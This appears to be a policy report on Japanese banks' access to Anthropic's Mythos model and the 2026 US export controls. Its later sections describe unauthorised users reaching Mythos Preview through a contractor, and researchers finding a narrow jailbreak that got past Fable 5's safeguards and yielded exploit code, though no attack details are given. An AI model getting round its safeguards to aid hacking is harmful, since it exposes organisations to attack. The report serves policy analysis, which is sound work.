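How much this helps depends on how much software the banks have in common. If two banks run the same commercial database, the same repair works for both. A flaw in one bank's custom-built payment software may exist nowhere else, and other banks would learn only how to look for similar mistakes. Katayama noted on June 2 that Japanese institutions make relatively wide use of on-premises systems, which run on their own equipment. These systems can still contain widely used software, so her remark doesn't establish how useful one bank's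 findings would be to others.

### Power, water and telecommunications

The Japanese government counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water. It is unknown whether any companies in these industries received Mythos, apart from the financial institutions.

On June 2, Katayama said she understood that other critical industries were included. When a reporter then asked her directly whether they were, she said only that Japan had listed the sectors it considered necessary, and referred the question to Matsumoto. Her earlier remark may have meant that Washington had agreed to cover these sectors, or only that Japan had asked it to.

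Matsumoto did not resolve the matter the next day. Asia News Network reported on June 5 that the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance had access to the model. It also reported that Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's cybersecurity lead and a former digital minister, had met visiting Anthropic executives on June 3. He then urged the government to consider how to extend access to Mythos across critical infrastructure, which suggests that the main operators were not already covered.

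The official YATA-Shield outline also suggests that other industries would come later, since it lists early work in the financial sector followed by expansion to other fields. Katayama had said on May 29 that certain financial institutions already had relationships of trust with the AI companies, and that she could not say whether the same approach would work in sectors without such relationships.

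On May 21 the communications ministry met representatives of telecommunications companies, broadcasters and local governments to discuss the risks of people misusing models such as Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026). The companies were there to strengthen their defences, so this contact with the government is not evidence of access either.

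Anthropic said that the organisations joining Glasswing in June came from industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. That list covers the whole expansion, so Japan's participants could all have been in government and finance. A Japanese utility might still benefit without using the model itself, because many of the new partners maintain software that organisations around the world rely on.

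### Contracts, payment and vendors

The two governments had arranged the banks' access, but Nikkei reported in May that the banks would first have to pass security vetting and sign agreements with Anthropic, according to FStech. Anthropic's June announcement did not set out its security requirements for new organisations.

The price is also unknown. Neither side has said whether the Japanese institutions got the free usage and published rate that Anthropic offered its first partners.

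Katayama said on June 2 that the government had paid nothing, but she was answering a question about fees in deals between private companies, so her statement may not cover the government's own use of the model. The next day Matsumoto declined to give the value of the dealings with Anthropic or describe the progress of the work. According to the report quoted by PulseAugur, he said these were not matters to discuss in public. His refusal leaves open who paid for the government's access.

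Outside IT vendors would do much of the work. Katayama said that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing in-house, and that an ordinary company would need specialists. She added that few people believed financial institutions had written all their own code. A bank with permission to use Mythos might therefore still need the contractor that built its payment system to set up the test, interpret the results and repair the flaws.

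Reporters asked whether the vendors also had access, and whether Japanese IT companies were among Glasswing's participants. Katayama answered neither question directly, but said vendors were part of the preparations in Japan's version of Glasswing and that "the other side" knew which ones had built the institutions' systems. This suggests Anthropic expected the vendors to be involved. She did not say whether their staff would work under a bank's contract or whether each vendor needed its own approval.

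Katayama said on June 24 that sending source code overseas had been a major concern in the financial sector. She welcomed Google's data centres in Japan for that reason, and contrasted Google with "some other companies", whose terms let them store customer data temporarily. She did not name these companies. She was comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, so she may have meant Anthropic, but her remarks do not establish the data terms of the Mythos contracts.

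### From access to testing

After Anthropic accepted an institution into Glasswing, the institution still had to satisfy the security requirements, sign a contract, bring in its vendors and set up somewhere to run the tests before it could scan its first program. Setting up the test environment takes care, because a model that tries out attacks could disrupt a live payment system.

These stages may explain why Katayama said on June 16, according to the Financial Services Agency, both that testing had started and that Japan was still setting up the environment for it. Most likely, some preliminary work had begun but full-scale testing had not. She did not say which recipients had started.

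## The case for giving allies early access

Supporters of early access for allies assume that Mythos's capabilities won't stay scarce for long. They expect rival developers to build similar models, some of which will be released without safeguards and used by criminals. Until then, defenders have a head start only if they can use such a model to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. If a bank gets access a year late, its attackers may have a similar model by then.

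Katayama made this case to the other G7 finance ministers in Paris on May 18. According to the Financial Services Agency, she urged them to reduce vulnerabilities together by "ensuring access to the frontier AI models among like-minded countries". She said afterwards that no country had been particularly negative about access. After meeting Bessent on May 12, she had said that Western partners must also keep "non-like-minded parties" from turning the technology into a weapon.

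Policy researchers call giving trusted defenders a capability before it spreads "differential access". IAPS, an American think tank, describes Project Glasswing as a programme of this kind in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Its *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recommends the approach for securing US government software and critical infrastructure. A country could accept this reasoning and still keep the head start for itself, so the case for including allies also depends on their weaknesses being partly America's.

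### How long the head start lasts

Bessent said on April 14 that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's. He called Mythos a "step function change", or sudden jump, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). Katayama thought in May that China could catch up in six months or a year. Anthropic's June forecast of six to twelve months was about many other AI companies, in any country. A June 3 letter to Bessent on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cited a prediction that others would have similar models within 18 months.

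These forecasts measure different things, but even the longest leaves little time for a bank with decades of old code. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, reached the same conclusion because Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Restricting Mythos would therefore only delay the arrival of comparable Chinese models.

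Tests since then suggest that rivals closed part of the gap quickly. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed roughly as well as Mythos at certain narrow bug-finding tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute rated it lower, putting it level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, could find flaws but rarely exploit them.

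Chinese models took longer to build complete attacks. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American evaluation in July, neither GLM-5.2 nor another Chinese model, Kimi K3, produced a full exploit, while the leading US models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. By late October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once. The security firm Irregular had not seen an openly available model do better, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

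Defenders with Mythos therefore still had an advantage more than six months after its launch, though it was shrinking. December was the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The part of the argument that matters most to Japan, that delay does harm, looks sound. Japan got access eight weeks after the first American partners. If the head start was six months, Japan had lost almost a third of it before it could begin testing.

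### Why finance comes first

On April 24 Katayama acknowledged that attacks on manufacturers and logistics companies could cause serious trouble, such as disrupted shipping. According to the Financial Services Agency, such attacks had not shaken confidence in the financial system, but she feared that an attack on closely linked banks would.

If attackers froze one large bank's payments at noon, other banks counting on that money in the afternoon would have to find it elsewhere. Customers would not know which banks the attackers had reached, so some would withdraw their savings from healthy banks. A factory that stops for a day loses a day's production, but its customers do not usually abandon other factories as a result.

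Her second reason was that criminals often go after money. On June 2 she said that most misuse of a model like Mythos would probably involve fraud, money laundering or payments diverted to the wrong recipient. She acknowledged the risks of terrorism and harm to national defence, but said that "economic crimes are clearly the most common", according to the Financial Services Agency. Financial firms suffered more data breaches in 2025 than any other industry, for the second year in a row, according to the letter on the Senate Banking Committee's site. This supports her only partly, because a data breach is not the same as a theft from an account.

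Her third reason was the volume of cross-border payments. Unlike a power company, which mostly serves customers in its own country, a large bank deals with foreign banks all day, and trouble at any of them can reach it.

These are good reasons to give finance early access, but they do not establish that it should come first. The most frequent crimes are not necessarily the most harmful, and a bank cannot process payments for long without electricity or a telephone network. Katayama seems to have accepted this, since she also raised other critical industries with Washington. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it instead looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a little-known company whose software runs in thousands of banks might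 deserve access before any single bank.

Katayama also had a commercial motive. She called finance one of Japan's major growth industries and said Japanese banks needed cyber defences at least as good as those of leading American banks. The next day, according to the Financial Services Agency, she said it was essential for them not to fall behind foreign competitors. Keeping its banks competitive is a good reason for Japan to ask for the model, but it gives the United States no reason to agree.

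### What the United States gains

An attack on a Japanese bank can hurt an American one even if the American bank's own defences hold. If the attack leaves a Tokyo bank unable to pay $5 million it owes the American bank, the American bank has to cover the shortfall. Mueller reported that the average transfer on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, was more than $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Attackers who control the Tokyo bank's systems could also send payment instructions that look genuine, and the American bank might act on them.

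Japanese and American banks may also run some of the same software, so a flaw that engineers find in Tokyo could lead to a patch that protects a bank in New York. Anthropic relied on a similar effect when it chose its new partners, most of which supplied critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own.

Bessent has come close to making this argument in public. According to Katayama, he agreed on May 12 that allies needed to respond to the threat together. Two days later he told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. He then said the government would build American best practices and values into its approach to the models and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not mention Japan's banks in the reported remarks. They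 suggest that he saw sharing as a way to spread American standards, which would suit a Treasury Secretary worried about China even if it did not protect payments.

After the June export-control directive, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a call for faster allied access, arguing that partners have to be able to trust American AI if Washington wants them to choose it over Chinese AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that the United States needs its allies' cooperation in return. American controls on advanced AI are unlikely to work without Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control important parts of the chip supply chain.

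Many security specialists also wanted allies to keep their access. Within a week of the directive, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. According to the German Marshall Fund, leading critics called the decision self-defeating and said it weakened the allies' shared defences.

The security benefit to America is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The Treasury's known worries in the spring were about American payment systems, and a failure at one Japanese bank would be much less serious than a Fedwire outage. How much an American bank gains from better defences in Tokyo depends on how much business it does there and how much software it shares with Japanese banks.

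### Would smaller banks be left exposed?

A reporter raised this objection with Katayama on April 24, before Japan had access, saying that regional banks and Shinkin banks, which are local cooperative lenders, seemed to have particularly vulnerable systems. She replied that the FSA supervised all of them and could not allow any loss of confidence, but she did not explain how the agency would protect them.

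She later answered that what the large banks learned would reach the others through shared IT vendors and the working group on AI threats. The group started with 36 members, from the megabanks to internet banks, along with the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mizuho's chief information security officer chaired it. Some banks without Mythos could therefore question Anthropic and the banks likely to be using the model.

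Even so, Katayama's reasons for putting finance first make the objection harder to dismiss. If banks are so closely linked that trouble at one can spread to others within hours, attackers have good reason to start with the weakest. The megabanks told her in April that there were limits to what any one bank could do alone, and a Shinkin bank can do much less than a megabank.

Early access for large banks could make small banks less safe for a while, and small banks will benefit from the megabanks' work only if they can install the resulting patches fast enough. If a megabank finds a flaw in widely used software and the vendor issues a patch, attackers can exploit the flaw at banks that have not yet installed it. The Financial Services Agency seems to have prepared for something like this. On May 22 it asked every institution it supervises to expect many vulnerabilities and patches in a short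 time, to treat the risk as a matter for senior management and to set up ways of responding promptly.

The United States took a similar approach at home. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks patch their systems and would do the same for smaller regional and community banks, Lawder reported. Anthropic also treated its small group of partners as a beginning, estimating in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. In the meantime it offered Claude Security, which banks outside Glasswing could in principle use. The product scans code and suggests repairs using Anthropic's public models, which were weaker than Mythos.

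The objection is a good argument for extending help to smaller banks quickly. Denying Mythos to the megabanks would not help regional banks, which would still face the same attackers and would have fewer repairs to install.

### Would more users mean more leaks?

The worry about leaks came true on the first day, April 7, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach two weeks later. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access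 when Bloomberg reported the story.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software firm Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He also assumed that China had already got in, reasoning that if a "random Discord online forum" could do it, a state could too. He offered no other evidence. He still said that defenders who did not use AI had "no chance, none" of keeping up with attackers.

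The April breach is weaker evidence against giving foreign partners access than it first appears. It happened before Japan had access, and the forum's members got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors. A few Japanese institutions would add little to a pool of thousands of users. Still, Japanese banks rely heavily on outside vendors to build and test their systems, and those vendors' staff would create the same kind of opening.

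Anthropic's main safeguard was its security requirements for new organisations, though outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. Remote access adds some protection. A bank sends its requests to Anthropic or to a cloud company such as Amazon, so an intruder at the bank could use Mythos for a time but could not copy it. Anthropic can cut off the account once it notices the intrusion, although the forum group kept using the model for two weeks. An intruder could also steal the bank's list of unrepaired flaws, and would still have the list after losing access to the model.

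Katayama herself thought access could become too wide. On June 16 she said that the global release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though it lasted only three days, might have increased the danger. She had no definite assessment from Washington, but thought Japan should plan for the worst and speed up its own testing, according to the Financial Services Agency. Her position depends on Anthropic and the US government being able to limit access to trusted institutions.

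A leak would do the most damage while attackers have nothing comparable, which is also when access is most useful to a bank. Waiting a year would make a leak less harmful, but the banks would lose their head start. The added risk of a leak seems worth taking for a few closely supervised banks, provided that Anthropic checks their vendors as carefully as it checks the banks.

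## The case for tighter American control

Some officials in Washington were less willing to take that risk because they saw Mythos as a strategic capability, and every foreign user as another route by which a rival such as China might reach it. The administration does not seem to have published a full argument for keeping such models at home. Its reasons appear instead in official letters and in what officials told reporters between April and June.

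### Why keep the model at home?

A hostile intelligence service with Mythos could search the software of thousands of American organisations at once and break into those that had not yet fixed their flaws. On June 12 an administration official said Anthropic's newest model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The case for early allied access uses similar reasoning, but the official wanted American agencies to finish their repairs before a bank in Tokyo got access.

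Staff and contractors at any company can misuse their accounts or lose control of them, but Washington has less power to vet or prosecute those at a foreign company. Remote access also only partly protects the model. An intruder with a customer's account cannot download Mythos, but could distil it by training a cheaper model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Anthropic has often warned of Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distilling its models.

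Anthropic had supplied much of the argument by calling Mythos too dangerous to release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect a government to believe you.

### The White House objects in April

On April 29 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. An administration official confirmed the opposition that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

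The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many new users without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted more access to the model for itself and had discussed AI with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House on April 17.

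These reports do not say how many of the 70 organisations were foreign, so they are evidence of opposition to a wider release, not to allied access in particular. An American hospital would have used as much computing power as a Japanese bank, and the shortage was temporary because Anthropic had already signed deals for more capacity.

Bessent made his promise to Katayama only thirteen days after the Journal's report. Either the White House had softened its position by then or Bessent was ahead of his colleagues. The White House's position had certainly softened by early June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Katayama said the Treasury had agreed to Japan's participation some time before the announcement, so the Japanese institutions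 were probably on that list, though no one has reported this.

Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more names. According to the Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The suspicion remains unproven, but the officials' complaint did not depend on it, because they had approved one set of users and learned afterwards that Anthropic had chosen a larger one.

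### An executive order, postponed and then signed

During the same weeks, the White House was working out how to check powerful models before companies released them. Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross took part, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Under their draft order, companies would volunteer their models for government testing, which would help find and patch weaknesses in public networks and critical infrastructure.

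Trump was due to sign the AI and cybersecurity order on May 21. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). He "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Sacks had told him that voluntary testing would in practice be a licensing system, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to a Politico story cited in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

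On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release and choose trusted partners to receive them early (Fortune, 2026). The final text also rules out any mandatory licence or permit for frontier models, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government.

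Japan got access the same day, which fits Katayama's guess that an executive order was delaying it. If so, the order probably delayed access for the other new Glasswing members too.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Katayama's other guess concerned a quarrel over a military contract. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models in February, and by early March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label, which no American company had received before, bars the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and stops contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, but the designation was still in force in mid-June, according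 to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

There is little evidence that this delayed Japan's access. The designation restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy, and did not limit whom Anthropic could serve abroad. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using Mythos Preview despite the dispute. The dispute may still have made officials slower to trust Anthropic's judgement about foreign customers, but nobody involved has said so.

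### From a warning to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5 before releasing it and Mythos 5 on June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new executive order.

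Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Bessent. Jassy did so that day, according to Herrera and Nolan, and added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Bessent, who had promised Mythos to Japan a month earlier, was now one of the officials demanding that Anthropic act.

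The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof". According to the Politico report reproduced in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act, received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything, but Sacks said publicly that Amodei had refused.

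Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Semafor's source said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, but Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

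The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone by ten that night. Its other models stayed on. The directive did not name Mythos Preview, although Katayama later described Japan's "Mythos" service as suspended.

### How serious was the finding?

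Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone had got past a safeguard, but described the jailbreak as narrow. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one particular thing it should refuse, while a universal one gives access to a wide range of dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

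Sacks said the same finding made a "cyber weapon" operable. Besides listing flaws, Amazon's report included one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic therefore tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that three weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found all the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

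Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But it named the models so that others could repeat the comparison, and the government has published no evaluation that contradicts it. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak gave an attacker little new.

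The government could still have been right to act quickly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials who learned on Thursday that one safeguard had failed could hardly know by Friday whether the rest would hold. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, sets out this defence of the directive, in which the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical argument later.

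This is a better argument for withdrawing Fable 5 than for banning Mythos 5. Mythos 5 never had the cybersecurity block, so a way around the block gave its users nothing new. The danger with Mythos 5 depended on who was using it, and the disputed Korean company is more relevant to that than Amazon's discovery.

Banning foreign users was also a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one just as easily. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. When that failed, they turned to export law, which could restrict only foreigners' access.

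### Can using a model count as exporting it?

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If a chipmaker in California shows controlled designs to a Japanese engineer it employs on a temporary visa, the law treats this as exporting the designs to Japan. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

If the engineer types a question into Fable 5, the company sends back an answer but keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, on its own servers. The designs would have taught the engineer how to make a chip, whereas the answer does not teach anyone how to make Fable 5.

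Many lawyers doubted that Commerce could control ordinary use of a model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

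The government's best reply is that distillation makes a model's answers valuable, so giving a foreign laboratory enough of them is a little like handing over the design. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished version.

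Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a different route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The law defines technology broadly enough that it might include an individual answer containing information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. He considers the government's authority at least plausible on its face. But the directive covered the models themselves, including all their harmless answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

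Lutnick cited two powers. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because its product may reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce often uses such "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing diversion, but knew of no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The requirement applied even to banks in Tokyo and hospitals in Britain.

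Four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

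Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". Forecast International was less sure the government would lose in court, because judges tend to give it leeway on national security. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit, so the company no longer needed a ruling to get the model back.

The Commerce Department would have had a much stronger case if it had controlled only the model's weights. But no customer receives the weights, so a rule limited to them would not have affected the Japanese banks' use of Mythos.

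### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, though Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. His letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he could change at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. A Japanese engineer at an approved bank in New York could therefore use Mythos 5, but a colleague at a bank in Tokyo could not.

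Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to existing users of Mythos Preview | Open to the public |
| June 12 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 | Approved US organisations may return | Still off |
| June 30 | No licence needed, but Anthropic is still discussing other partners with the government | No licence needed |
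| July 1 | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Open to the public again |

Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests during routine programming. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

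Officials had clearly wanted such promises. Lutnick's letter of June 26 credited Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. But neither side has published an agreement making the withdrawal conditional on the four undertakings, and Anthropic said some of them reflected work it was already doing. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

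### Control without a ban

Anthropic accepted government control in principle. Days before the directive, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. It objected to a secret letter with no stated test for what would count as safe.

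The administration was also moving towards more control, without a new law. An official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). DW reported that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Trump's order still described the review as voluntary, but HSF Kramer, another law firm, questioned in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary it could be now that the government had imposed export controls on a company that had taken part.

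Sudden bans also undermined the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that cutting off all foreign users from the best models so abruptly showed that the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Testing before release would have addressed the worry about Fable 5's safeguards with much less disruption, since nobody depends on an unreleased model. It would not settle which foreign organisations should have Mythos, but the government had already found a narrower method for that. Some weeks before the directive, it asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and the other users kept their access. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly complied.

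## The case against depending on a foreign supplier

Even a narrower method leaves the decision in Washington. A Japanese bank needs Anthropic's permission to use Mythos, and the June directive showed that it also needs the US government's consent. Critics argue that a country should not build its defences on a service that another government, however friendly, can switch off. Those with influence in Tokyo want Japan to be able to carry on if it loses an American model, but they do not propose giving those models up.

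### Who makes the argument

The Japanese government was planning to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese AI months before Anthropic announced Mythos. In December 2025 officials were preparing a national strategy to do so, with better pay for researchers and a new supercomputer, according to Digital Watch's *Japan pushes domestic AI to boost national security*.

In May 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published *AI White Paper 2.0*, which warns against relying too heavily on foreign companies but accepts that Japan would struggle to build everything itself. The paper calls for "AI sovereignty", which News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* explains as the ability to make independent decisions about critical AI technology, data and infrastructure while still working with other countries. Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of the House of Representatives, played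 a central part in compiling the proposals. The party says its three earlier white papers became government policy.

A June 19 draft of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated a week after the directive, said Japan must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". It named government, defence and critical infrastructure as areas where Japan needed more autonomy and resilience. The Cabinet approved the plan on July 14, keeping the aim of avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

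The directive gave the policy's supporters their best example, though it did not create the policy. *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post, said the American restrictions on Fable and Mythos had highlighted the risks of relying on AI from abroad.

A Taiwanese report on Japanese companies' fears of losing their AI supply, *日本企業憂AI供應斷鏈 富士通倡議「主權AI」戰略* (吳, 2026), quotes Naoki Shinjo of Fujitsu's research arm as saying that even an ally can't be sure of access. Most people had once thought it harmless for American companies to hold Japan's data because the United States was an ally. The report argues that if foreigners control the "choke points" (the main computing systems and the routes to them), an emergency could paralyse business and public services.

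Fujitsu has a commercial interest in this argument because it is promoting its own "sovereign AI" strategy, from chips and servers upwards. On July 16 it gathered executives to advance that strategy, including some from the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. The American chipmaker Nvidia also took part.

### What the supplier gets to see

A model has to read a bank's source code to search it for flaws, so if the model runs on servers in the United States, the bank has to send its code there. A thief who stole a copy could search it for the same flaws the bank was hoping to find first.

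Sending the code abroad is risky, and so is letting the supplier keep it. Katayama said on June 24 that Google's terms address both risks, since the code can stay in Japan and Google promises not to store customer data or train models on it. She found this "somewhat reassuring", according to the Financial Services Agency. The draft AI plan raised a similar worry about trade secrets and other sensitive information leaking overseas.

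Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the rule caused real problems with customers, but that it needed the data to study and stop jailbreaks. Neither Anthropic nor the Japanese banks have said whether the Mythos contracts contain a similar rule.

A bank might reasonably want its supplier to keep some records of its requests. If an intruder took over the bank's account and used it to plan attacks, those records would help the supplier notice. The bank has to weigh that protection against the risk of keeping a copy of its code on someone else's machines.

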